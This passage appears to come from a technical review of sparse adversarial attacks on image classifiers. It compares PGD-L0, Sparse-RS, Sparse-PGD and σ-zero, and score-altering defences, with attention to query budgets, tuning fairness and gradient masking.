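| Model passes, if a backward pass counts as one forward pass | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Model passes, if a backward pass counts as two forward passes | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Time on the experimenter's machine, one pass after another | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time on that machine with 10 restarts side by side, at best | 3 seconds | 25 seconds |
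| Time if the target is a remote service | 3 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Queries visible to the model's owner during the search | 0 | 5,000 |

Which attack is more efficient depends on how compute is measured. When compute is counted in model passes, the two attacks need the same amount if a backward pass takes 1.5 times as long as a forward pass. PGD-L0 needs less if the ratio is lower and more if it is higher. Running time depends on the hardware, because PGD-L0's restarts are independent and a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Parallel processing speeds up a label-only attack less, because most of its queries depend on earlier answers.

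The comparison also depends on how many budgets the experimenter wants to test. PGD-L0 needs 2,000 steps here because it covers ten budgets, whereas the label-only attack gives a full curve from one run. For a single budget, PGD-L0 needs 200 steps and takes less compute in every row.

When the target is remote, a query count is a reasonable stand-in for time, fees and the risk of detection, the three drawbacks that *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) lists. PGD-L0's query count is zero however long the attack runs. The count also omits the effort of getting the weights, which may be none for a public model and prohibitive for a private one. Zhou and colleagues therefore use PGD-L0 as a reference for success at a given sparsity, but not for sparsity at a given number of queries.

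Plotting both kinds of attack on one axis doesn't make the comparison equal. Zhong and Liu plotted their white-box attack, Sparse-PGD, and the score-based Sparse-RS against the number of iterations, up to 10,000. Against most of their models, Sparse-PGD was far ahead below 1,000 iterations, while Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000. But each Sparse-PGD iteration includes a backward pass. If that takes as much computation as two forward passes, 1,000 iterations of Sparse-PGD correspond to 3,000 of Sparse-RS. The white-box lead is therefore smaller than it looks when the attacks are compared at equal computation, though it is larger when they are compared at equal exposure to the model's owner.

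### Restarts, starting images and tuning

Restarts require only more computation from a white-box attacker, but they use up a black-box attacker's query budget. Ten restarts within 20,000 queries leave 2,000 for each. A white-box attacker can also check every result privately and submit only one that works.

A label-only attack has the advantage that it can start from a photograph of the target class, which may contain helpful colours and shapes. PGD-L0 does not use one. But if the label-only attack can only restore original values, the values it doesn't restore stay as they were in the starting image, while PGD-L0 can choose any valid colour. An unsuitable photograph could therefore make the label-only attack look weak. Trying several could make it look strong, so a fair account would include the queries used on the unsuccessful photographs.

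Differences in tuning are harder to see in a results table. Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with several white-box attacks besides PGD-L0 and didn't tune them all equally. They chose a key setting of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack by grid search, which means trying a list of values and keeping the best. They ran that attack for 1,000 iterations when untargeted and 10,000 when targeted. They ran another attack, VFGA, with its default settings. A baseline left at its defaults may do worse because nobody adjusted it to the model.

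Black-box attacks can benefit from tuning that doesn't appear in their query counts. Researchers usually have the target model on their own machines, so they can try settings on it freely. Testing 10 settings on 100 images takes 5 million queries if each run on an image uses 5,000. A real attacker would have to send those queries to the target service, or tune on a different model and hope the settings carry over.

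Suya and colleagues found black-box papers in which the new attack had more access than the older attacks it was compared with. In one case, they gave the older attack a substitute model too, and the new attack no longer outperformed it.

### Defences that alter the returned scores

Score-based attacks depend on receiving the classifier's actual scores. Several defences published in 2026 alter the scores a service returns but leave the classifier and its top label unchanged. They can make a query attack much weaker without making the classifier itself more robust to adversarial examples.

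Dashtbani and colleagues' Random Logit Scaling (RLS) multiplies the logits, the raw class values from which the model computes its probabilities, by a new random positive number $m$ for every query. If classes $i$ and $j$ had probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the returned probabilities satisfy

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

The order of the classes stays the same, but the gaps between them vary from query to query. For example, a model might give two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $m=0.5$, the attacker sees about 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. The attacker then makes a useful change that brings the true probabilities to 55% and 45%. If the next query has $m=5$, the attacker sees 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points, and so discards the change.

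Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS against BruSLeAttack, a score-based sparse attack from the team behind SparseEvo. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with a limit of 100 changed pixels and 10,000 queries. Without the defence, BruSLeAttack succeeded on every image. Its success rate dropped to 46.8% when $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 37.3% when it ranged from 0.5 to 1,000.

Attackers can reduce the randomness by submitting each candidate several times and averaging the outputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, a score-based attack that changes square patches, averaging 100 outputs per candidate raised the success rate from about 36% to 73% under the widest range of $m$. RLS therefore works partly by increasing the number of queries attackers need to get useful information.

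Javeri and colleagues use the model's own gradients, not randomness, to choose probabilities that lead the attacker in a wrong direction, so repeating a query gives the same misleading answer. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, this defence lowered BruSLeAttack's success rate from 79.8% to 38.6%. They report no loss of accuracy, but the returned probabilities are less faithful and each prediction takes about 15% longer.

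A third defence, *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), changes only the highest score. As its true lead over the second-highest score shrinks, the reported lead jumps up and down, so the attacker can't tell which changes to the image help. On 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 labelled correctly, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. The strongest of the paper's four versions of the attack, which sometimes accepts apparently worse images, reduced the defended accuracy to 60.9%.

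These results still depend on which attacks the experimenters tried. Fu and colleagues also tested a 2022 defence called AAA, one version of which makes an attack's improvements look like setbacks. Accuracy was 73.4% under the standard Square Attack but fell to 22.2% when the attack switched direction after getting stuck.

None of these defences hinders an attacker who has the weights. The attacker can compute the original scores and gradients directly, and an image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended service, because both return the same top label. PGD-L0's success rate would therefore not change. Label-only attacks should also work as before. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this for RLS, and Fu and colleagues say that their defence neither helps nor hinders such attacks.

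The nesting argument still holds, since a score-based attacker can ignore the false scores and use only the labels. But BruSLeAttack uses the scores, so its success rate on the defended ResNet-50 fell by up to 63 points even though the network didn't change. A large gap between PGD-L0 and a score-based attack can therefore come from the scores the service returns.

An experimenter has to run PGD-L0 on the original classifier to see this. If they calculate gradients through the altered output, PGD-L0 may fail as well. A large RLS multiplier, for example, can push the top probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. An attacker with the weights would remove the multiplier.

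## Experiments that remove the gradient from the same attack

One way to isolate the gradient's effect is to run the same attack twice, once with true gradients and once with gradients estimated from queries. Croce and colleagues did this with PGD-L0 when they tested Sparse-RS, their own score-based attack. They tuned each version separately, so the two runs differ in more than the gradient, but the comparison is still the most direct evidence of what PGD-L0 gains from white-box access.

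### How Sparse-RS searches

Sparse-RS is a random search, which means that it proposes random changes and keeps those that help. For an untargeted attack with a budget of $k$ pixels, it works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each an extreme colour, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1.
2. Submit the image and record the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.
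3. Restore a few of the changed pixels and give the same number of unchanged pixels random extreme colours.
4. Submit the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is negative, which means the model mislabels the image, or until the queries run out.

With $k=50$ and 10,000 queries, the attack swaps about eight pixels at a time at first and one at a time towards the end. Every image it submits is within the pixel limit, so the attack needs no projection.

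Croce and colleagues analysed a simplified version to explain why this takes so few queries. The model is linear with two classes, and each of its $d$ inputs is 0 or 1, so flipping an input always changes the score by the same amount. The attack swaps one input at a time and needs $k$ flips that all belong to the $m$ most damaging ones. If it still lacks $j$ of the $k$, the next swap adds one with probability

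$$\frac{j}{k}\cdot\frac{m-k+j}{d-k},$$

because it has to remove a poor choice and pick a good one. At the start all $k$ are missing and the attack finds them one by one, so the expected number of queries is the sum of the reciprocals of these probabilities:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{k\,(d-k)}{j\,(m-k+j)}.$$

For $d=50{,}176$ and $k=50$, finding the best 50 inputs would take about 4 million queries, but finding any 50 from the best 10% would take only about 2,300. Measuring the effect of every input separately would take 50,177 queries. Neural networks aren't linear, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but they suggest how an attack can succeed without learning which pixels matter most.

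### PGD-L0 with true and estimated gradients

The main test used 500 ImageNet validation images and two normally trained networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, an older convolutional network. The attacks were untargeted and could change 50 pixels. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image, except for CornerSearch, which had about 600,000. JSMA-CE is another gradient attack, which Croce and colleagues adapted from the older JSMA. The table gives robust error, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

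| Attack | What the attacker uses | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-L0 | true gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD-L0 | gradients estimated from scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| JSMA-CE | true gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA-CE | gradients estimated from scores | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images) | scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

PGD-L0 lost 25.6 points on VGG and 29.4 on ResNet-50 when it used estimated gradients instead of true ones. With the same access and number of queries, Sparse-RS outperformed this estimated-gradient version by 36.8 and 44.0 points, which put it 11.2 and 14.6 points above PGD-L0 with true gradients. Someone who saw only the comparison between Sparse-RS and true-gradient PGD-L0 might wrongly conclude that gradients are useless against these networks.

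Robust error understates this loss because it includes images that the networks misclassified before any attack. The success rates that Croce and colleagues report for the black-box attacks imply about 121 such images for VGG and 111 for ResNet-50. On the remaining images, PGD-L0's success rate fell from about 83% to 49% on VGG and from about 76% to 38% on ResNet-50.

Croce and colleagues call CornerSearch "only partially comparable" because its query limit is larger. Its initial test of eight colours at every pixel takes 401,408 queries, 40 times the budget of Sparse-RS. They also ran it on only 100 images because it was so slow.

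### What the estimate leaves of PGD-L0

The estimated version of PGD-L0 draws the same kind of random direction $s$ as NES. It submits two images for each direction, one moved slightly along $s$ and one moved slightly against it, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\mu s)-L(x-\mu s)}{2\mu}\,s,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\mu$ is a small step. The method follows *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). In the untargeted tests, Croce and colleagues used one direction per gradient step.

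With one direction, $\hat g$ is $s$ multiplied by a number. PGD-L0 then divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which removes the number's size but keeps its sign. The two queries therefore determine only whether the attack moves along $s$ or against it.

The average step per colour value also grew from 0.05 with true gradients to 5 with estimated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steps this large leave nearly all the colour values of the selected pixels at 0 or 1 after clipping. A pixel that has already changed has little advantage in the next selection, because its change is at most 1 per colour value and the random step is usually much larger. The projection therefore selects an almost entirely new set of 50 pixels each time. In effect, the attack tries up to 5,000 nearly random sets of pixels and hardly builds on its earlier attempts.

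Croce and colleagues chose these settings because they worked best. Using more directions per step gave a similar success rate but took more queries. The 25.6-point loss on VGG therefore compares an attack that uses the real gradient with one that is close to guessing. An attacker with enough queries to estimate the gradient well might lose much less. The number of steps can't explain the loss, since the white-box version ran for only 2,000 steps.

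The query counts also look like what guessing would produce. With 150 pixels on VGG, estimated PGD-L0 succeeded on 68.1% of the correctly labelled images, and the median, including failures, was only 42 queries. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the successful runs averaged about 380. The attack apparently fooled the easy images quickly but made little progress on the others.

Estimating the gradient works much less well when the attack must produce one particular class. In targeted tests with 150 pixels, the black-box attacks had 100,000 queries, and each gradient estimate used 50 directions and was added to the estimate from the previous step. Replacing the true gradient with this estimate still lowered PGD-L0's success rate from 62.8% to 0.4% on VGG and from 67.8% to 1.4% on ResNet-50. Sparse-RS reached 98.2% and 95.6%, so PGD-L0 failed even though the scores contained enough information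 for a targeted attack.

### Why JSMA-CE did better without true gradients

JSMA-CE improved by 7.0 points on VGG and 5.2 on ResNet-50 (35 and 26 more images out of 500) when it used estimated gradients. The appendix shows that the two versions search in different ways, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that a noisy estimate is more useful than the gradient itself.

The white-box version changes one pixel at a time. It finds the pixel with the largest gradient, sets each of its colours to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign, then recalculates the gradient and repeats until it has changed 50 pixels. It follows a single path and never undoes a change.

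The estimated version always measures the gradient at the original image and keeps adding to the same estimate. After every 10 queries, it changes the 50 highest-ranked pixels together and tests whether the result fools the model. A full run therefore tests 1,000 candidates. These tests don't count towards the query limit, so the attack can submit up to 11,000 images in total.

The candidates can differ a lot because the gradient estimate remains noisy. Even after 5,000 directions, the typical error in an entry is about 5.5 times the size of a typical gradient entry. The pixel ranking therefore keeps changing, which gives the black-box attack many partly random attempts, while the white-box version follows only one path. This is probably the main reason the black-box attack does better.

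JSMA-CE may also have benefited from the larger steps it uses to estimate the gradient. It shifts colour values by about 0.01, roughly 400 times as far as PGD-L0 does, and so measures the slope of a somewhat smoothed loss. That slope may predict the effect of large colour changes better than the exact slope at one point.

Gradient masking is a less likely explanation, because PGD-L0 did much better with true gradients on the same two networks. It would be useful to test the white-box JSMA-CE with 1,000 varied attempts too. Without that test, the anomaly is weak evidence about the value of gradients.

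### Patches and frames

Croce and colleagues also tested attacks that can recolour a square patch or a thin frame around the image. The gradient attacks here are forms of PGD. The table gives success rates on VGG and ResNet-50, in that order.

| Region and goal | True gradients | Estimated gradients | Best Sparse-RS variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 patch, untargeted | 98.3% / 82.2% | 55.1% / 40.6% | 87.8% / 79.5% |
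| 40 × 40 patch, targeted | 99.4% / 94.8% | 23.9% / 18.4% | 72.7% / 55.6% |
| Frame 2 pixels wide, untargeted | 100% / 100% | 57.6% / 70.6% | 90.2% / 94.0% |
| Frame 3 pixels wide, targeted | 100% / 100% | 16.1% / 40.6% | 65.7% / 88.0% |

The untargeted frame test is better controlled than the PGD-L0 test. Both versions of the frame attack could take 1,000 gradient steps, although the step size was 0.05 with true gradients and 0.1 with estimated ones. Replacing true gradients with estimated ones reduced the attack's performance by 42.4 points on VGG and 29.4 on ResNet-50.

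Random search beat estimated gradients in every row, as it did with 50 scattered pixels, but it never beat true gradients. A frame attack only has to find good colours, because the pixels it changes are fixed. The set of permitted frames is also convex, so PGD can move through it gradually. This suggests that PGD-L0 loses to Sparse-RS because it is bad at choosing pixels, rather than because gradients contain too little information.

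Some gradient attacks also do well with scattered changes. When Croce and colleagues limited the number of colour values that could be changed, instead of the number of pixels, the white-box attack PDPGD came close to Sparse-RS in the untargeted test. Its robust errors were 89.6% on VGG and 87.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 92.8% and 88.8% for Sparse-RS. In the targeted test with 150 colour values, PDPGD did better, with success rates of 92.8% and 94.2%, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

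### Models trained to resist attacks

The ImageNet networks had not been trained to resist attacks, which may have made random changes unusually effective. Croce and colleagues therefore also attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples. One was trained against changes with a limited L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the other against changes with a limited L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes). The attacks could alter up to 24 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

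| Attack | Robust error, L2-trained | Robust error, L1-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-L0, true gradients | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| CornerSearch | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Sparse-RS was still ahead of PGD-L0, by 17.0 and 8.3 points, so its lead doesn't depend on the model being undefended. But the comparison doesn't include a version of PGD-L0 with estimated gradients, so we can't tell how much PGD-L0 gained from its gradients on these networks, or how much Sparse-RS gained from its better search.

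CornerSearch did worse than PGD-L0 here, although it used more than 17,000 queries, while Sparse-RS was limited to 10,000. So a black-box attack with a high query limit doesn't always beat PGD-L0 under a pixel limit.

### Attacks that can change every pixel

Removing the gradient can weaken an attack much less when the attack may change every colour value by a small amount. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compared PGD with SPSA, which follows the same basic scheme but estimates the gradient by averaging over many random directions. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed for only 0.2% of images.

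*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap for another network, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. In both cases, the gradient strengthened the attack by about four points, compared with 25 to 30 for PGD-L0 on ImageNet.

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of queries. The 2019 test used 8,192 samples for each of 40 steps, or more than 300,000 queries on an image that resists the attack. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 colour values, so the expected error of each estimate is about 0.6 times the length of the gradient. Estimated PGD-L0 uses a single direction on a 224 × 224 image, which raises the expected error to about 390 times the length of the gradient.

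Attacks on every pixel also tolerate errors better because they don't have to rank the pixels. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this with a single PGD step on 1,000 ImageNet images. They gave the attack the correct direction for a random 20% of the colour values and random directions for the rest. Only about 60% of the directions were correct, counting lucky guesses, but the step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

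Better gradient estimates can also recover some of the loss without any extra access to the model. Ilyas and colleagues gave several attacks 10,000 queries against Inception v3, another ImageNet network. NES failed on 22.2% of images. Their own method cut this to 4.6% by using the fact that gradients change little from one step to the next and tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels. The measured benefit of gradient access therefore depends on how well the black-box attack estimates the gradient.

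### Square Attack against PGD

Among attacks that can change every pixel, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the most similar to Sparse-RS. It starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly chooses a random square, pushes its colours to the limits of the permitted change, and keeps the new image if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

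The kind of random change an attack tries greatly affects how many queries it needs. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, with changes limited to 0.05 per colour value, Square Attack fooled the model on every image and averaged 73 queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with scattered pixels whose colour values moved up or down independently, the average rose to 401. Like Sparse-RS, Square Attack also beat an attack that estimates gradients, in this case Ilyas and colleagues' method, which averaged 727 queries when it succeeded and failed on 1.4% of the images.

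Square Attack usually didn't beat an attack with true gradients, though. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran Square Attack with 5,000 queries alongside an improved PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the accuracy of three of their models after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

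| Adversarially trained model | Improved PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from Mądry and colleagues | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| ImageNet | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| MNIST, from Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 88.56% |

In the main comparison, the improved PGD was stronger than Square Attack on 27 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models with a limit on each colour value. Square Attack was stronger on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied on the other. Sparse-RS's lead over PGD-L0 therefore doesn't reflect a general advantage of random search over gradients.

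Gradient masking can also make Square Attack more effective than PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST model trained against small changes to every pixel, but limited the L2 norm of the change to 2.0. Even with 100 restarts, PGD left the model with 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. They attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking, which doesn't affect Square Attack because it never uses local gradients.

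Estimated gradients can help for the same reason. Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans each image before classifying it. The cleaning takes so many steps that the gradient vanishes before it reaches the input. SPSA, which estimates gradients, lowered the accuracy to 10%. The strongest attack in the defence's original evaluation, which used gradients from the undefended network, had lowered it to 75%.

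A white-box attack can also fail because of its loss function. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the improved PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while Square Attack reduced it to 47.99%. The model's raw class scores were so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient was almost zero. With five restarts and a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the same gradient method reduced accuracy to 44.50%, lower than Square Attack did.

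## How strong PGD-L0 is as a reference

A white-box result shows how vulnerable a model is only if the attack finds most of the adversarial images that exist, and PGD-L0 often misses many. Newer gradient attacks find more within the same pixel limit, and tests of these attacks show roughly how many PGD-L0 misses on different kinds of model.

### Sparse-PGD

PGD-L0 keeps a single list of colour changes and uses the size of each change to decide which pixels stay in. In Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu separate the two jobs by writing the change as

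$$\delta = p \odot m.$$

Here $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask with 1 for at most $k$ pixels and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The attack can therefore store a colour change for a pixel whose mask value is currently 0.

Updating $p$ is easy because each colour value only has to stay in the valid range. The attack moves the values by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, as ordinary PGD does. The mask is harder to update because its entries are either 0 or 1 and can't change gradually. Sparse-PGD therefore gives each pixel $i$ a continuous score $\tilde m_i$, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and puts the $k$ pixels with the highest scores into the mask.

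This creates a new problem. A small change in the scores usually leaves the same pixels selected, so the loss doesn't change and its exact gradient with respect to the scores is zero. Zhong and Liu get around this by ignoring the selection when they calculate the gradient. They act as if the score, squeezed between 0 and 1 by the sigmoid function $s$, multiplied the colour change directly. The gradient for pixel $i$ is then

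$$g_i = s'(\tilde m_i)\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_{ij}}\,p_{ij}.$$

The sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied the stored colour change, and $s'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Pixels outside the mask also get this update, so a pixel that narrowly misses selection can build up its score over several steps until it is selected, whereas PGD-L0 resets the pixel's colour change to zero each time it misses.

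The attack has two versions. The projected version updates the stored colours of only the selected pixels, which improves the current choice. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a promising colour.

Zhong and Liu added the parts of Sparse-PGD one at a time to PGD-L0 without restarts, on a CIFAR-10 model trained against changes with a limited L1 norm. With 20 pixels, PGD-L0 left the model with 49.4% accuracy. Splitting the change into $p$ and $m$ weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Continuous scores then lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and redrawing them at random whenever the mask got stuck lowered it to 18.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better search over pixels. Song et al. likewise describe Sparse-PGD as a remedy for PGD-L0's tendency to get stuck.

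### The attacks on the same models

Zhong and Liu ran their main test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 15 models, with a limit of 20 pixels. They ran both versions of Sparse-PGD for 10,000 steps and gave Sparse-RS 10,000 queries and settings they had tuned. PGD-L0, which runs for 20 iterations by default, made one untargeted and nine targeted attacks on each image, and each attack had up to five restarts of 300 steps. If every attack used all its restarts, that is 15,000 gradient steps per image, so a lack of computation can't explain the results.

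The table gives robust accuracy for six of the models, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it survived Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD.

| Training | No attack | PGD-L0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | All but PGD-L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
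| Against L∞ changes | 84.6% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Against L2 changes | 89.8% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Against L1 changes | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Against PGD-L0 | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, was stronger than PGD-L0 on all 15 models. Against the better version of Sparse-PGD, it won on eight, lost on six and tied on one. Someone who used PGD-L0 as the only white-box reference would have wrongly concluded that Sparse-RS always beats gradient-based attacks.

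With 20 pixels, PGD-L0 almost always succeeds against the ordinary model, but so does nearly any attack. With 10 pixels, that model kept 11.5% accuracy under PGD-L0, compared with 0.5% under either Sparse-RS or projected Sparse-PGD. A large pixel budget can therefore hide how weak PGD-L0 is as a reference.

The results for Sparse-RS also depend on its 10,000 queries. Its performance drops sharply below about 100 iterations, and Zhong and Liu got trivial results when they used it for adversarial training with 20 iterations. With enough queries, it beat PGD-L0 and the other older white-box attacks tested, SparseFool and SAIF, so a claim that it is stronger than PGD-L0 should include the number of queries.

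### Gradient masking

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking as a defence hiding its gradients, so that it appears strong but remains weak. The measured white-box success rate is then too low, so the model's measured robust accuracy is too high.

The bottom two rows of the table show how large the error can be. On the model trained against PGD-L0, more than half of the images survived PGD-L0 with a 20-pixel limit, but only 2.4% survived the other attacks. On the model trained against Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS fooled the network on at least 19.9% of the test images that unprojected Sparse-PGD couldn't break, so those images had adversarial examples within the limit.

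When a black-box attack outperforms a gradient attack, the result suggests that something went wrong with the gradient attack, but it doesn't show why. Zhong and Liu blame the pixel limit, because projecting onto a non-convex set often moves the image in a very different direction from the gradient. On this view, the attack could be unable to follow even an accurate gradient.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a more direct test. It starts from a bound on the error of the gradient's prediction. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at pixel $i$, $v$ the colour change, and $\Delta M$ the true effect on the margin, the correct class's lead over the next class. For a pixel with three colour values,

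$$|\Delta M-\langle g_i,v\rangle|\le \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colours change. The corresponding error is tiny for ordinary PGD's small steps, but it can be large when a sparse attack turns a black pixel white in one move.

The experimenters stopped a search partway and compared the effect of adding each pixel, as predicted from the gradient, with the true effect. Before step 1,000, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine publicly available CIFAR-10 models. On two models trained against Sparse-PGD it was negative, at −0.29 and −0.13, so ranking pixels by the gradient there was worse than ranking them at random. On two ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. PGD-L0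 ranks pixels by a similar quantity and keeps the top ones, which is probably part of why it does so badly on such models.

A misleading gradient needn't ruin a white-box attack, though. PGD-L0 and Sparse-PGD both accept every step, even one that makes the image less adversarial. The paper gives a simplified case with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information and the attack moves to a new set regardless of the result, each set succeeds with probability at most

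$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10},$$

or about one in 70 million. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time, and keeps only the swaps that help, needs about 300 steps.

The attack proposed there, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines this rule with gradients. It uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, but keeps the choice of pixels partly random. It then checks the real loss and undoes any swap that doesn't improve it. When the experimenters removed this check, the share of images the attack failed to break rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. Much of what looks like gradient masking in sparse attacks may therefore come from relying too heavily on the gradient, which an attacker with access to the weights can avoid.

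### Why Sparse-AutoAttack pools its attacks

No single attack in Zhong and Liu's table was the strongest on every model, so they combined the best ones in Sparse-AutoAttack, named after AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's earlier ensemble of attacks that can change every pixel. Sparse-AutoAttack first runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD on the images that are unbroken, and finally Sparse-RS on whatever remains. Each attack gets up to 10,000 iterations. In the last column of the table, an image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds.

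The ensemble's robust accuracy can't be higher than that of its strongest member, and it's often lower because the members fail on different images. On the model trained against L∞ changes, Sparse-RS alone left 8.5% of images correctly labelled and the ensemble left 6.7%. Of the 10,000 test images, Sparse-PGD must therefore have broken about 180 that Sparse-RS missed. On the model trained against Sparse-PGD, however, Sparse-PGD breaks few images that Sparse-RS misses. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that projected Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS on three of five models. The largest gap was on a vision transformer, where it left 30.5% of images unbroken and Sparse-RS left 40.3%.

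Pooling makes sense here because the experimenter wants to know how robust the model is. Any adversarial image within the pixel limit proves that the model is vulnerable at that point, whether or not the attack used gradients. But the pooled number doesn't rank the attacks. The order in which the attacks run doesn't affect the pooled number, but it would affect a tally of which attack broke each image, since the first attack would be credited with every image that several could break. Zhong and Liu chose their order mainly to save time. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an image that no attack breaks takes the equivalent of up to 70,000 forward passes: 30,000 for each version of Sparse-PGD and 10,000 for Sparse-RS.

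The ensemble also gives a better estimate of what PGD-L0 misses. On Zhong and Liu's ten models trained against L∞, L2 or L1 changes, PGD-L0 failed to break 1.8 to 4.8 times as many images as the ensemble did. In the GRS tests, the range was similar, 1.8 to 5.8, for PGD-L0 and another gradient attack, σ-zero, on public CIFAR-10 models. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 of 18 combinations of model and settings, and no more than one percentage point weaker on 17, so the ensemble isn't an upper limit on attack strength either.

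### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, took a different approach and removed the fixed budget. Their attack looks for the smallest number of changed colour values that fools the model. A gradient can't reduce this number directly, because a colour value counts as 1 as soon as it changes at all, however slightly. They replaced the count with

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001,$$

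where $d$ is the number of colour values. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. Because the count now falls smoothly as a change shrinks, gradient descent can push small changes towards zero.

The attack minimises $\hat\ell_0/d$ plus a loss that becomes zero when the model mislabels the image. While the label is correct, the attack lowers the correct class's lead. Once the model mislabels the image, the attack only reduces $\hat\ell_0/d$. If this restores the correct label, the attack goes back to lowering the lead.

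The smooth count still leaves many tiny nonzero changes, so after each step σ-zero deletes every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold slightly if the current image fools the model and lowers it otherwise. The number of changed values can grow and shrink, so the attack can move gradually from one set of pixels to another, which PGD-L0's fixed limit prevents. In a test on one CIFAR-10 model, the median was 32 changed values with this deletion step and 3,070 out of 3,072 without it. Adjusting the threshold mattered much less, since keeping it fixed left the median at 32 and lowered the success rate at 50 changed values from 73.0% to 71.7%.

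Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks on the CIFAR-10 test set. They gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, because each gradient step uses a forward and a backward pass, which they counted equally. The table shows the results with 50 changed colour values. They call these numbers success rates, but the numbers are robust errors because they include images that the model mislabelled before the attack. Higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

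| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against L∞ changes | Trained against L1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-L0 | 88.9% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-RS | 100.0% | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 100.0% | 89.2% | 58.6% |
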